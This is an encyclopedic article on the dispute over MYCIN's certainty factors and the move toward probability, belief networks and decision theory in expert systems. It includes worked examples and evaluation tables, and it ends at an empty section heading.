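# Normative expert systems: replacing certainty factors with probability and decision theory

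## Certainty factors in MYCIN and the case for them

A normative expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field. It follows the rules of probability and recommends the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The idea came out of a dispute over certainty factors, a different way to handle uncertainty that Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan of Stanford University devised for the medical program MYCIN and published in 1975. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz, David Heckerman, John Breese, Max Henrion and others argued for a return to probability and decision theory. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, published by Horvitz, Breese and Henrion in 1988, surveyed what that return would involve.

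Some expert systems are called "normative" to distinguish them from programs that imitate specialists. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) wrote in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* that traditional expert systems are useful to a confused or tired user but tend to duplicate the experts' errors. Their program, Pathfinder, helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. MYCIN came before Pathfinder, and its builders had reasons for using certainty factors.

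### Expert systems and their rules

An expert system reasons with knowledge that its builders have drawn from human experts. The name came into general use only around 1975, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. The knowledge usually took the form of if-then rules. Engineers interviewed a specialist to work out the rules one at a time and entered them into the program, and a separate, general-purpose part of the program chained them together.

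MYCIN helped doctors choose antibiotics, at first for blood infections and later for meningitis. Treatment for both often has to start before the laboratory has identified the organism. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives one of MYCIN's rules in English translation: if an unidentified organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows in air, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN worked backwards from what it needed to establish. It searched for rules that bore on the question, then for rules that bore on those rules' conditions, prompting the doctor for information along the way.

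The dispute is about that 0.8. An earlier Stanford program, DENDRAL, worked out chemical structures from mass spectrometry and needed no such numbers because its rules were categorical. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recalled in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that MYCIN's specialists instead said a set of observations "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion. MYCIN's developers first planned to attach ordinary probabilities to the rules.

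### Bayes' theorem and the early diagnosis programs

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in. If P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis beforehand (the prior) and P(h|e) its probability once the evidence e is known (the posterior), then

P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e)

The arithmetic is easier in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

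*Probability, clinical decision making and hypothesis testing* gives the example of a test that is positive in 70% of patients with a rare disease and 2% of patients without it, a likelihood ratio of 35. If one patient in a thousand has the disease, a positive result raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 35 to 999, a probability of only about 3.4%. If the doctor already put the chance at one in ten, the same result raises it to about 80%.

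Probabilities become harder to specify when there is more than one finding. Two findings are conditionally independent given a disease if, once the disease is known, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Fever and a fast pulse are generally not conditionally independent, since fever speeds up the pulse whatever the illness. If twenty yes-or-no findings are conditionally independent, twenty probabilities per disease are enough. Otherwise, a full description of a single disease needs a probability for practically every one of their 1,048,576 possible combinations.

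The first diagnosis programs assumed that findings were independent of one another given the disease, and that each patient had exactly one of the diseases on the list. Under these two assumptions, known together as simple Bayes (or, disparagingly, "idiot Bayes"), a program multiplies each disease's prior probability by the probability of every observed finding given that disease, then rescales the results to add up to one. Homer Warner's group in Utah applied the method to congenital heart disease in the early 1960s. Later in the decade, Anthony Gorry's program at MIT also chose the next question to ask. In Leeds, F. T. de Dombal's group tested their program on 304 patients who arrived with acute abdominal pain during 1971. Its top-ranked diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient.

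That result is striking, but the problem suited the method. Seven diagnoses covered more than 97% of the Leeds patients, and an operation often showed whose diagnosis was correct. The method was less suited to larger fields, where patients can have two diseases at once and findings tend to occur together. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman wrote that the simple-Bayes assumptions had made expert systems practical to build but were often inaccurate, and that most AI researchers who had concerns about probability in the 1970s were concerned about such practical limits. Some of them seem to have mistaken the faults of these assumptions for faults of probability itself.

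### How certainty factors work

A certainty factor, or CF, is a number from −1 to 1 attached to a rule, and it measures how much the evidence raises or lowers belief in the conclusion. It stands for a change in belief and not for a level of belief. In 1975 Shortliffe and Buchanan defined it through two other quantities, a measure of belief (MB) and a measure of disbelief (MD):

MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)) if the evidence raises the probability of h, otherwise 0

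MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h) if the evidence lowers it, otherwise 0

CF = MB − MD

MB is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 removes half of the 0.8 of doubt, so its CF is 0.5. When a hypothesis starts out very unlikely, the CF is almost equal to the posterior probability. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.70 gives a CF of 0.697. Buchanan and Shortliffe traced much of the confusion between CFs and probabilities to this similarity. They argued that priors could be ignored because, with many possible organisms and no other information, each prior is small. They also acknowledged that MYCIN used the same model for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5.

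Experts gave CFs directly rather than deriving them from these formulas, and the program combined them. In Shortliffe's illustration of the Enterobacteriaceae rule, the organism is gram-negative with certainty 1.0, a rod with 0.8 and aerobic with 0.6. MYCIN takes the minimum for conditions joined by "and", here 0.6, and the maximum for those joined by "or". The serial rule then multiplies the certainty of the premise by the rule's own CF of 0.8, giving 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If a second rule supports the same conclusion at 0.5, the parallel rule combines the two. For positive CFs X and Y it gives X + Y(1 − X), so the total becomes 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74.

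MYCIN also treated any condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less as not established and abandoned the rule. Shortliffe chose this cutoff empirically, to keep the program from pursuing weak leads and asking the doctor about them. The cutoff applied to a rule's conditions but not to the CF on its conclusion, so very weak rules could still add up. Two rules at 0.1 give their shared conclusion a certainty of 0.19, too low for other rules to use, but a third raises it to 0.271, which is above the cutoff.

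Many pieces of weak evidence can combine into a high CF. Ten rules with a CF of 0.2 combine to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, and ten at 0.1 reach 0.65. This may be reasonable if the rules rest on separate clues, but if they describe one clue in ten ways, the program can assign near certainty to a conclusion with very little evidence. The result also depends on how the rules are written. With a single rule "if A or B or C, then D" and a CF of 0.5, a patient with all three signs gets 0.5. If the rule is split into three with the same CF, as MYCIN's format encouraged, that patient gets 0.875. Buchanan and Shortliffe acknowledged both effects. They said that some fields would need a modified combining function, but that the fast build-up never became a serious problem in infectious disease.

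Conflicting evidence did cause a problem that they had to fix. The original program kept running totals of MB and MD and subtracted one from the other at the end. Eight or nine supporting rules with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8 would bring MB to about 0.999. Let a single contrary rule with a strength of 0.8 succeed, and the result was 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199, just under the cutoff. One objection had wiped out everything. Bill van Melle, a member of the team, redefined the combination of a positive and a negative CF as

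(X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))

and from about 1977 the same evidence gave 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99. The patient's hypothesis went from "not known" to nearly certain without any change in the evidence. The new answer is surely the more sensible one. Still, the team reached it by noticing that the old answer looked wrong, and nothing in the model had warned them.

### The defenders' case

The first argument for certainty factors was that experts could not supply the probabilities that Bayes' theorem requires. Published frequencies existed for a few things, such as the causes of meningitis at different ages, but most of MYCIN's knowledge was clinical judgment, which did not follow the rules of probability. In their 1975 account, Shortliffe and Buchanan described an expert who gave 0.7 to the conclusion that a gram-positive coccus growing in chains is a streptococcus. Probability theory then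 requires 0.3 for the conclusion that it is not. The expert objected because the observations were evidence for streptococcus, and he did not see how they could also be evidence against it. With certainty factors, he could give 0.7 to streptococcus without giving any support to the opposite conclusion.

The second argument was that certainty factors required only one number per rule, which is about as much as a busy specialist will give. The team knew what they were giving up. In January 1976 Shortliffe circulated an internal memo that set out five alternative models and argued for careful consideration of one that used prior probabilities. Nobody implemented it, because time was short and, above all, MYCIN was already performing well. Some of the team preferred a one-number scheme in this field to what Buchanan and Shortliffe called "a more theoretically sound calculus" that needed two or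 more estimates per rule. They added that an expert who could be more precise would usually have the prior and posterior probabilities and would not need a CF.

The team could also add rules one at a time, because each was meant to stand by itself, and MYCIN grew from 200 rules to almost 500 by 1978. This was a practical advantage, but the project's emails from early 1976 show that it was less secure than it looked. Victor Yu, the physician who wrote the meningitis rules, agreed that adding a rule was easy but found justifying it harder. He thought that a newcomer's addition to the older blood-infection rules would probably cause a malfunction.

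William Clancey, then a student on the project, tested the idea with an example about umbrellas. He wrote three rules for expecting rain, based on a forecast of a 20% chance (0.1), many clouds (0.1) and summer (−0.9). With all three true, he would have put rain at 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain are stronger evidence in summer, when he expected neither. The combining function gave −0.71, and Van Melle's later version gives −0.88, which is even further from his estimate. Clancey's remedy was to merge rules whose premises interact, and he admitted having assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular."

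Patrick Suppes, a Stanford professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, asked whether the model was supposed to show how expert physicians do think or how they ought to think. The team replied that it was meant to do neither. They wanted a high-performance program whose decisions were comparable to those of experts and intelligible to both experts and practicing doctors. This is a fair engineering goal, and it means that the case for certainty factors depends on how well the program performs.

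### The meningitis evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) provides the best evidence on MYCIN's performance. An earlier trial, on blood infections, was hard to interpret because the judges were not blinded and disagreed with each other. For the 1979 study, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten diagnostically difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all one hundred prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater judged it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

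| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where a treatable pathogen went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
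| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, against a faculty average of 55.5%, and it prescribed drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the doctors who treated the patients missed nothing, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough.

Only two ratings out of eighty separate MYCIN from the best of the faculty, and ten cases are few, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged. Their statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equal, but not that MYCIN beat the specialists. It is safe to conclude that MYCIN did as well as the Stanford faculty, which was impressive for the 1970s, but the result is much weaker evidence for certainty factors. Yu and colleagues attributed the program's success to its detailed knowledge, its systematic approach, its grounding in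 experienced clinicians' judgment and its being up to date, and did not list its method of combining CFs.

### Did the numbers matter?

In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the same ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's CF to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, a CF could only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and with two, only 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Intervals | Cases (of 10) in which the therapy changed | Cases (of 10) in which the list of organisms changed |
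|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0 | 1 |
| Five | 0 | 3 |
| Four | 1 | 2 |
| Three | 1 | 5 |
| Two | 3 | 9 |

With three intervals, the recommended therapy changed in one case out of ten, and with two intervals, it changed in three out of ten. This is a good reply to the complaint that the experts' numbers were made up. They were rough, but it hardly mattered whether a rule was given 0.7 or 0.8.

But Clancey and Cooper varied only the numbers and used the same combining function in every run, so the experiment tests how precise the CFs had to be, not whether the method of combining them was sound. MYCIN did not rely heavily on that method anyway. Buchanan and Shortliffe reported that its chains of inference were short and that, for all but a few key questions, a single rule often supplied the conclusion, leaving nothing to combine. The choice of therapy was even more stable, because one drug covers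 many organisms. Buchanan and Shortliffe accepted the point in Barclay Adams's 1976 analysis of the model that if MYCIN had needed to name the single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the highest CF would identify it.

### What went into a certainty factor

Buchanan and Shortliffe acknowledged that most CFs mixed probability with costs and benefits, which matters more for the later argument than any of the arithmetic. For example, one rule suggests treating a burned patient for *Pseudomonas* but leaves out several other organisms that can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* is aggressive, often fatal and resistant to most common antibiotics, so the rule writers gave it extra weight so that it was never overlooked. A CF could also include the writer's doubt about the rule itself. A 0.2 might mean a fairly exact rise in probability or a hunch that some connection existed.

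Raising a certainty factor because an infection is dangerous makes medical sense, since a doctor should worry more about infections that kill, but it makes the number hard to revise. Suppose an expert thinks *Pseudomonas* has a 10% chance of being present but writes 0.4 because missing it would be a disaster. If a safe new drug becomes available, or a hospital finds that the organism is twice as common on its own wards, the 0.4 should change. Nobody can tell by how much, because there is no record of how much of it reflected probability and how much reflected fear of the consequences. The team had begun to notice this problem by February 1976, when Shortliffe proposed that the meningitis rules separate the question of which organism is present from the question of which organisms the treatment should cover.

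## The case for probability: what certainty factors assume

Shortliffe and Buchanan offered certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory. Within a year, J. Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital showed that much of the model was probability theory with unstated assumptions. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams (1976) used Bayes' theorem to derive MYCIN's rules for combining findings that point the same way. The derivation works only if the findings are independent of one another, both in the whole population and within the groups with and without the disease.

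These assumptions limit the numbers that an expert can consistently give. Suppose that one patient in eleven has a disease and that a finding with an MB of 0.7 raises the probability to 8/11. Under Adams's assumptions, each finding multiplies the probability by a fixed factor, here eight. A second finding can then multiply it by at most 11/8, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so its MB must be below 0.04. An expert who gives it an MB of 0.3 contradicts the first judgment, and MYCIN's rules did not include the priors needed to detect the contradiction.

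Adams also showed that CFs can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8, their CFs are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher.

Buchanan and Shortliffe reprinted a shortened version of the critique in their 1984 book. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they agreed that Adams had specified the assumptions correctly, but said that the limitations had had "minimal impact" on MYCIN's performance. Adams also thought that MYCIN's short chains of reasoning had protected it. This defends MYCIN well, but the model soon spread to other fields. In *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*, van der Gaag noted its wide use in EMYCIN (MYCIN's reasoning program without the medical rules) and in similar tools for building expert systems. People who built systems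 with these tools could not assume that the limitations would matter as little in their own fields.

### The definition and the combining rule

The 1975 definition of a CF is also inconsistent with MYCIN's parallel rule for combining CFs. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and two independent findings each have a likelihood ratio of 9. Either finding alone raises the odds to 1 to 1 and the probability to 0.5, so the definition gives it a CF of (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 0.44. Together they raise the odds to 9 to 1 and the probability to 0.9, for which the definition gives a CF of 0.89. The parallel rule gives 0.44 + 0.44 × 0.56, which is only 0.69.

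The gap arises because the definition measures each finding's effect relative to the doubt remaining when it arrives. When the second finding arrives, the probability is already 0.5. The finding removes 0.4 of the remaining 0.5, so its CF at that point is 0.8. Horvitz and Heckerman (1986), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used a more extreme case, with a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood ratio of 99. In that case, a finding has a CF of about 0.5 if it comes first and 0.98 if it follows another of the same strength, but MYCIN allowed only one number per rule.

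Heckerman also argued that the definition makes the answer depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose the initial probability is 0.4 and two findings have CFs of 0.7 and −0.5. If the positive finding comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the negative one comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. A later article, *Certainty factor theory: Its probabilistic interpretations and problems*, disputes one of Heckerman's arguments, and this one does seem open to challenge. The two answers differ because the calculation keeps both CFs fixed while the probability changes, and under the 1975 definition the CFs would generally change with it. So the example shows that the definition is incompatible with fixed CFs, not that it is incoherent.

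### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Heckerman's repair was to drop the definition and keep the combining rule. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986), he took the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted, such as indifference to the order of the evidence, and looked for probabilistic quantities that had them. Every candidate turned out to be a function of the likelihood ratio L. One of them reproduces MYCIN's rule exactly:

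CF = (L − 1) / L if L is at least 1

CF = L − 1 if L is below 1

A finding that supports a hypothesis has a likelihood ratio L of at least 1, and its CF satisfies 1 − CF = 1/L. For two such findings with CFs X and Y, the parallel rule gives X + Y(1 − X). This equals 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y), or 1 − 1/(L₁L₂). Combining the CFs therefore multiplies the likelihood ratios, as Bayes' theorem requires for independent findings.

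Van Melle's change brought the formula for conflicting evidence into line with Bayes' theorem as well. In the example that led him to make it, the CF of 0.999 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and the CF of −0.8 to a ratio of 0.2. The product of the ratios is 200, which corresponds to a CF of 0.995, the same value his formula gives.

This reading also explains why the expert who gave 0.7 to streptococcus refused to give 0.3 to its negation. A CF of 0.7 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3.3, and the same finding has a CF of −0.7 for "not streptococcus". The 0.3 he rejected was a level of belief, the probability left over for everything else, and did not imply that the finding supported everything else. Probability can express his judgment with one number per rule, though it still needs a prior to turn the change in belief into a level of belief. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed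 the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as a "weight of evidence" in 1878, and Alan Turing later arrived at it independently.

However, MYCIN's experts had not been giving likelihood ratios. Heckerman reported that in the early days the team asked questions like "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?", which call for a level of belief. If the program treats the answer as a change in belief, it counts the prior again with every rule. For a hypothesis with even odds and a finding that has no bearing on it, the correct answer is 0.5, and three such findings would combine to 0.875. Adams's objection about ranking also still applies when CFs are defined by likelihood ratios. In his example, the less probable hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of 16 and the more probable one 2.25, so the less probable one still has the higher CF, 0.94 against 0.56.

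### Independence given the negation

The repaired model multiplies likelihood ratios, which is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent given the hypothesis and also given its negation. Simple Bayes needs independence only given each hypothesis. With two competing hypotheses, these requirements are the same because each hypothesis is the other's negation. With three or more, the negation of one hypothesis is a mixture of the others, and that mixture changes as evidence comes in.

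Suppose that three hypotheses are equally likely and that exactly one of them is true. They give each of ten findings a probability of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the findings are independent given each hypothesis. All ten turn up. Simple Bayes is exactly right here. Odds-likelihood updating, which multiplies the odds of each hypothesis by one fixed ratio per finding, gives something else:

| Hypothesis | Probability of each finding | Likelihood ratio at the start | Simple Bayes | Odds-likelihood updating | The same, rescaled to add up to 100% |
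|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 2 | 95% | 99.8% | 57% |
| Second | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5% | 76% | 43% |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.29 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The fixed ratio goes wrong on the second hypothesis. At the start, the negation of this hypothesis is an equal mixture of the first and the third, which gives a finding a probability of 0.5, so the finding favors the second hypothesis by 0.6 to 0.5. After one finding, the first hypothesis is four times as likely as the third, and the mixture gives the next finding a probability of 0.68. From then on, each finding is evidence against the second hypothesis, but the fixed ratio still raises its probability. The right hypothesis still comes first, which may help explain why MYCIN performed adequately, but a doctor would treat a 43% chance of a second disease very differently from a 5% chance.

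Johnson (1985) proved in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* that, under the double assumption that findings are independent given each hypothesis and given its negation, at most one finding can change the probability of any given hypothesis if there are three or more mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses. For two findings E₁ and E₂, summing the independence condition for each negation over all n hypotheses gives (n − 2) × P(E₁) × P(E₂) = (n − 2) × P(E₁ and E₂). With two hypotheses, both sides are zero and the equation adds no constraint. With three or more, the findings must also be independent in the population as a whole, which, combined with the double assumption, makes at least one of them irrelevant to each hypothesis.

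Johnson pointed out that independence given each hypothesis is often reasonable, at least as an approximation. Two instruments that measure the same quantity may have unrelated errors, so their readings are independent once the true value is known. But if we know only that the true value isn't 7, the readings will still tend to agree, because both depend on the true value.

This objection succeeds. Certainty factors were meant to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of simple Bayes, but their combining rule requires stronger ones. MYCIN violated these stronger assumptions because it chose among many possible identities for an organism.

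### The burglar alarm

Heckerman and Horvitz traced these problems to modularity, the property that a rule can be applied regardless of how its premise was established or what else is known. Logical rules are modular. For example, if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, no matter how we learned that they are parallel or what else we learn later. Their paper *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1988) distinguished modularity from a weaker property, that a programmer can add or delete a rule without editing the others. MYCIN's rules had the weaker property, and people assumed they were modular too.

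Heckerman's main example in *The Certainty-Factor Model* adapts a story by Jin Kim and Judea Pearl. Mr. Holmes gets a call from his neighbor Dr. Watson, a practical joker, who says Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. A second neighbor, Mrs. Gibbons, who drinks a little but is more reliable, reports the same. Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and hears a radio report of one.

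A belief network represents this as a directed graph. Each uncertain variable is a node, and arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each of the two calls, and from earthquake to the radio report. Each node carries a table of its probabilities given the nodes that point to it:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | 0.95 after a burglary alone, 0.2 after an earthquake alone, 0.96 after both, 0.01 after neither |
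| Watson calls | 0.8 if the alarm sounds, 0.4 if not |
| Gibbons calls | 0.4 if the alarm sounds, 0.04 if not |
| Radio report | 0.9 after an earthquake, 0.0002 otherwise |

The missing arrows also represent Holmes's beliefs. No arrow runs from burglary to Watson's call because Holmes believes that a burglary affects the call only by setting off the alarm. He would add one if he suspected Watson of being the burglar. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table, so the network needs only twelve numbers, whereas six yes-or-no variables would otherwise require 63. Any other probability can be calculated by adding up the probabilities of the states that fit the evidence.

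The rule-based version has five rules. Watson's call supports the alarm with a CF of 0.5 and Gibbons's call with 0.9. The alarm supports burglary with 0.99, the radio report supports an earthquake with 0.9998, and an earthquake supports the alarm with 0.95. All five CFs agree with the network's likelihood ratios (Watson's is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, which gives a CF of 0.5), so any difference in the answers comes from the method, not the numbers.

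| Evidence | Probability of alarm | Probability of burglary | CF for burglary from the true likelihood ratio | CF for burglary from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| Two calls | 17% | 0.16% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Two calls and radio report | 73% | 0.06% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Radio report only | 12% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.94 |

The methods agree on the two calls. The rules give 0.95 for the alarm and 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94, for burglary. The true likelihood ratio is 16, which also corresponds to a CF of 0.94. But the probability of a burglary is only about 1 in 600, so anyone who reads 0.94 as a level of belief will call the police much too soon.

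In the probability model, the radio report of an earthquake makes the alarm more likely but burglary less likely, because the earthquake already accounts for the alarm. This is called explaining away, and the certainty-factor rules cannot represent it. They pass any increase in belief in the alarm on to burglary, whatever its source, so the CF for burglary rises to 0.99. The error is worse in the last row. Although nobody has phoned, the rules treat news of an earthquake as evidence for burglary as strong as two neighbors reporting the alarm.

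Heckerman considered fixing this with a negative rule from earthquake to burglary, with a CF of −0.7, but objected that an earthquake is evidence against burglary only when there is an alarm to explain. Without the calls, the earthquake report should make no difference, but the rule applies anyway. With the calls, −0.7 is too weak, since the CF for burglary after the report would still be 0.96, when it should be 0.83. A value of −0.94 would do much better, giving 0.79 with the calls and about 0 without them. But it works only by canceling the false inference from earthquake to alarm to burglary, so the right CF for one rule depends on another rule, which violates modularity. If Holmes buys an alarm that ignores earthquakes and deletes the rule connecting the two, the negative rule remains. News of an earthquake then cuts the CF for burglary after two calls from 0.94 to about 0.01, although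 earthquakes no longer affect the alarm.

A rule-based program can get the right answers if it has a separate rule for every combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz (1987), in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, showed how quickly the number of rules grows. If Holmes realizes that it is April 1 and that he played a trick on his neighbor a year ago, the number of combination rules doubles. In the network, he adds one node with an arrow to the phone call and reassesses only the table for that call. Networks are therefore modular in the more limited sense that a change affects only the nodes whose incoming arrows change. However, a table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no cause.

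The same remedy works for evidence with a common source. Heckerman borrowed an example from Henrion, in which radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths at Chernobyl. If all three reports come from the same telephone interview, they provide little more evidence than one report would, but the parallel rule counts them as three independent reports. A network accounts for the shared source by including the interview as a node.

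### Judging effects from causes

MYCIN's rules had to run from evidence to hypothesis, which in medicine usually means from effect to cause. Heckerman cited work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggesting that people are more comfortable judging from cause to effect. A doctor finds it easier to say how often a disease causes a fever than how likely a patient with a fever is to have the disease.

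Henrion's explanation was that the probability of a symptom given a disease is a fairly stable property of the disease, while the probability of the disease given the symptom also depends on how common the disease and its rivals are. In the alarm example, the 0.95 chance that a burglary sets off the alarm depends on the device. If burglaries became ten times as common, that number would stay the same, but the probability of a burglary given an alarm would rise from 0.9% to 8.6%. The alarm's likelihood ratio would also stay the same, but it does depend on how common the other causes are. If Holmes moved to a place where the chance of an earthquake was 10%, the ratio would fall from about 94 to 33. With a belief network, the expert gives the stable numbers and the program calculates the reverse probabilities. This weakens the old complaint that specialists could not supply probabilities, since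 MYCIN's format had required them in the harder direction.

### What survived

Shortliffe came to accept much of this. He co-wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* (1992), which described the theoretical and practical limits of his own model and called belief networks a promising approach to building expert systems.

The old combining rule reappeared in Bayesian networks. Lucas (2001), in *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks*, argued that critics had underestimated the principles behind certainty factors, because network builders had reinvented some of them. His main examples were the noisy-OR and the noisy-AND, two standard shortcuts for filling in large probability tables. The noisy-OR assumes that each cause can produce the effect by itself, and that whatever blocks one cause operates independently of whatever blocks another. *The Hidden Elegance of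 Causal Interaction Models* (2019) gives the probability of the effect when two causes are present as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is MYCIN's parallel rule for positive CFs. The rule even fits Heckerman's alarm example, where 0.95 for a burglary and 0.2 for an earthquake combine to 0.96. For an effect with ten possible causes, the noisy-OR needs ten numbers, while a full table needs 1,024.

Lucas is right about the formula, and the reduction in table size matters because large tables are the main practical difficulty with a network. But the formula means something different in a noisy-OR, where the numbers are probabilities of an effect given its causes, and the expert chooses to assume independence for a single node where it seems plausible. MYCIN applied the formula to every conclusion, mostly reasoning from effects back to causes, and gave its experts no way to avoid the independence assumption.

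## The case for decision theory: utilities and influence diagrams

When Holmes's neighbors call, the chance of a burglary is about 0.16%. To decide whether to drive home, he must also weigh the inconvenience of the drive against what he could lose. Horvitz and colleagues argued in a 1988 paper for using decision theory as a whole, not just its rules of probability. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), Henrion, Breese and Horvitz adapted that paper for a wider AI readership and pointed out that traditional AI had paid little attention to people's preferences or attitudes to risk.

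Advocates of decision theory wanted expert systems to state preferences explicitly and separately from beliefs, so that builders could revise one without changing the other. MYCIN's builders could not do this with their *Pseudomonas* rule because its certainty factor combined the chance of an infection with the danger of missing it.

### Why expected utility?

A utility is a number that expresses how much a person values an outcome. It isn't obvious that a sensible person should care only about expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that it follows from four conditions on how a person chooses between gambles:

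- Given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- If B lies between A and C in their ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If they prefer A to B, they still do when the same chance of some third outcome replaces part of each.

Anyone who satisfies these conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Utility need not be proportional to money. For example, someone who prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 is risk-averse, and their utility rises more slowly as the sums get larger. The third condition also provides a way to measure utilities, because the probability that makes a gamble between A and C exactly as good as B shows where B's utility lies between theirs.

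Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The Dutch-book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is a justification for the rules of probability themselves. Suppose a doctor's degree of belief is 0.7 that an organism is a streptococcus and 0.1 that it isn't, and that he will buy or sell bets at those prices. He sells one ticket for $7 that pays $10 if it is a streptococcus, and another for $1 that pays $10 if it isn't. He collects $8 but must pay out $10 whatever the laboratory finds. If his two degrees of belief added up to more than 1, he would lose by buying the tickets instead.

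*A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning* (Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, 1986) revived a defense of probability that does not involve betting. The physicist Richard Cox had shown decades earlier that a few intuitive properties of a measure of belief lead to the axioms of probability. One is that belief in a statement determines belief in its negation.

These arguments support consistency but don't guarantee accuracy. A pathologist who thinks Hodgkin's disease is ten times as common as it is can satisfy every axiom and still give bad advice. The fourth condition is also controversial, because Maurice Allais found in the 1950s that many people's choices violate it. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz acknowledged that not everyone who examines the axioms finds them compelling. But doubts about the fourth condition don't support using certainty factors, which have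 no theory of choice behind them.

### Improving on the expert

Decision theory is normative. It sets out how people should choose, given their beliefs and preferences, while a descriptive theory sets out how they actually choose. Psychologists had found that people's choices consistently differ from what decision theory recommends. Some proponents of certainty factors and fuzzy set theory argued that this favored their methods, because a program that departs from probability might be closer to human thinking.

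Henrion and colleagues replied that there was virtually no evidence that these schemes modeled human thinking better. They also thought imitating human thinking was the wrong goal. People's biases under uncertainty are a reason to give them normative aids, just as their weakness at mental arithmetic is a reason to give them calculators.

Builders of normative expert systems distrusted experts' overall judgment but still took every number from them, so they asked experts easier questions. An expert who would struggle to say which treatment is best, all things considered, may still judge how often a disease causes a symptom, or how bad one outcome is compared with another. Decision theory then combines these judgments, which people do badly on their own. If an expert can't say whether a probability is 0.7 or 0.8, the analyst tries both and sees whether the recommendation changes. Often it doesn't,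 so the estimate needs no more work.

Critics also complained that doctors would not trust a program whose reasoning they could not follow. Henrion and colleagues took this more seriously, and agreed that a bare list of expected utilities would persuade few people. They described several remedies. One program, QXQ, explained in words which outcomes made one decision better than another, and others itemized the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

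### Influence diagrams

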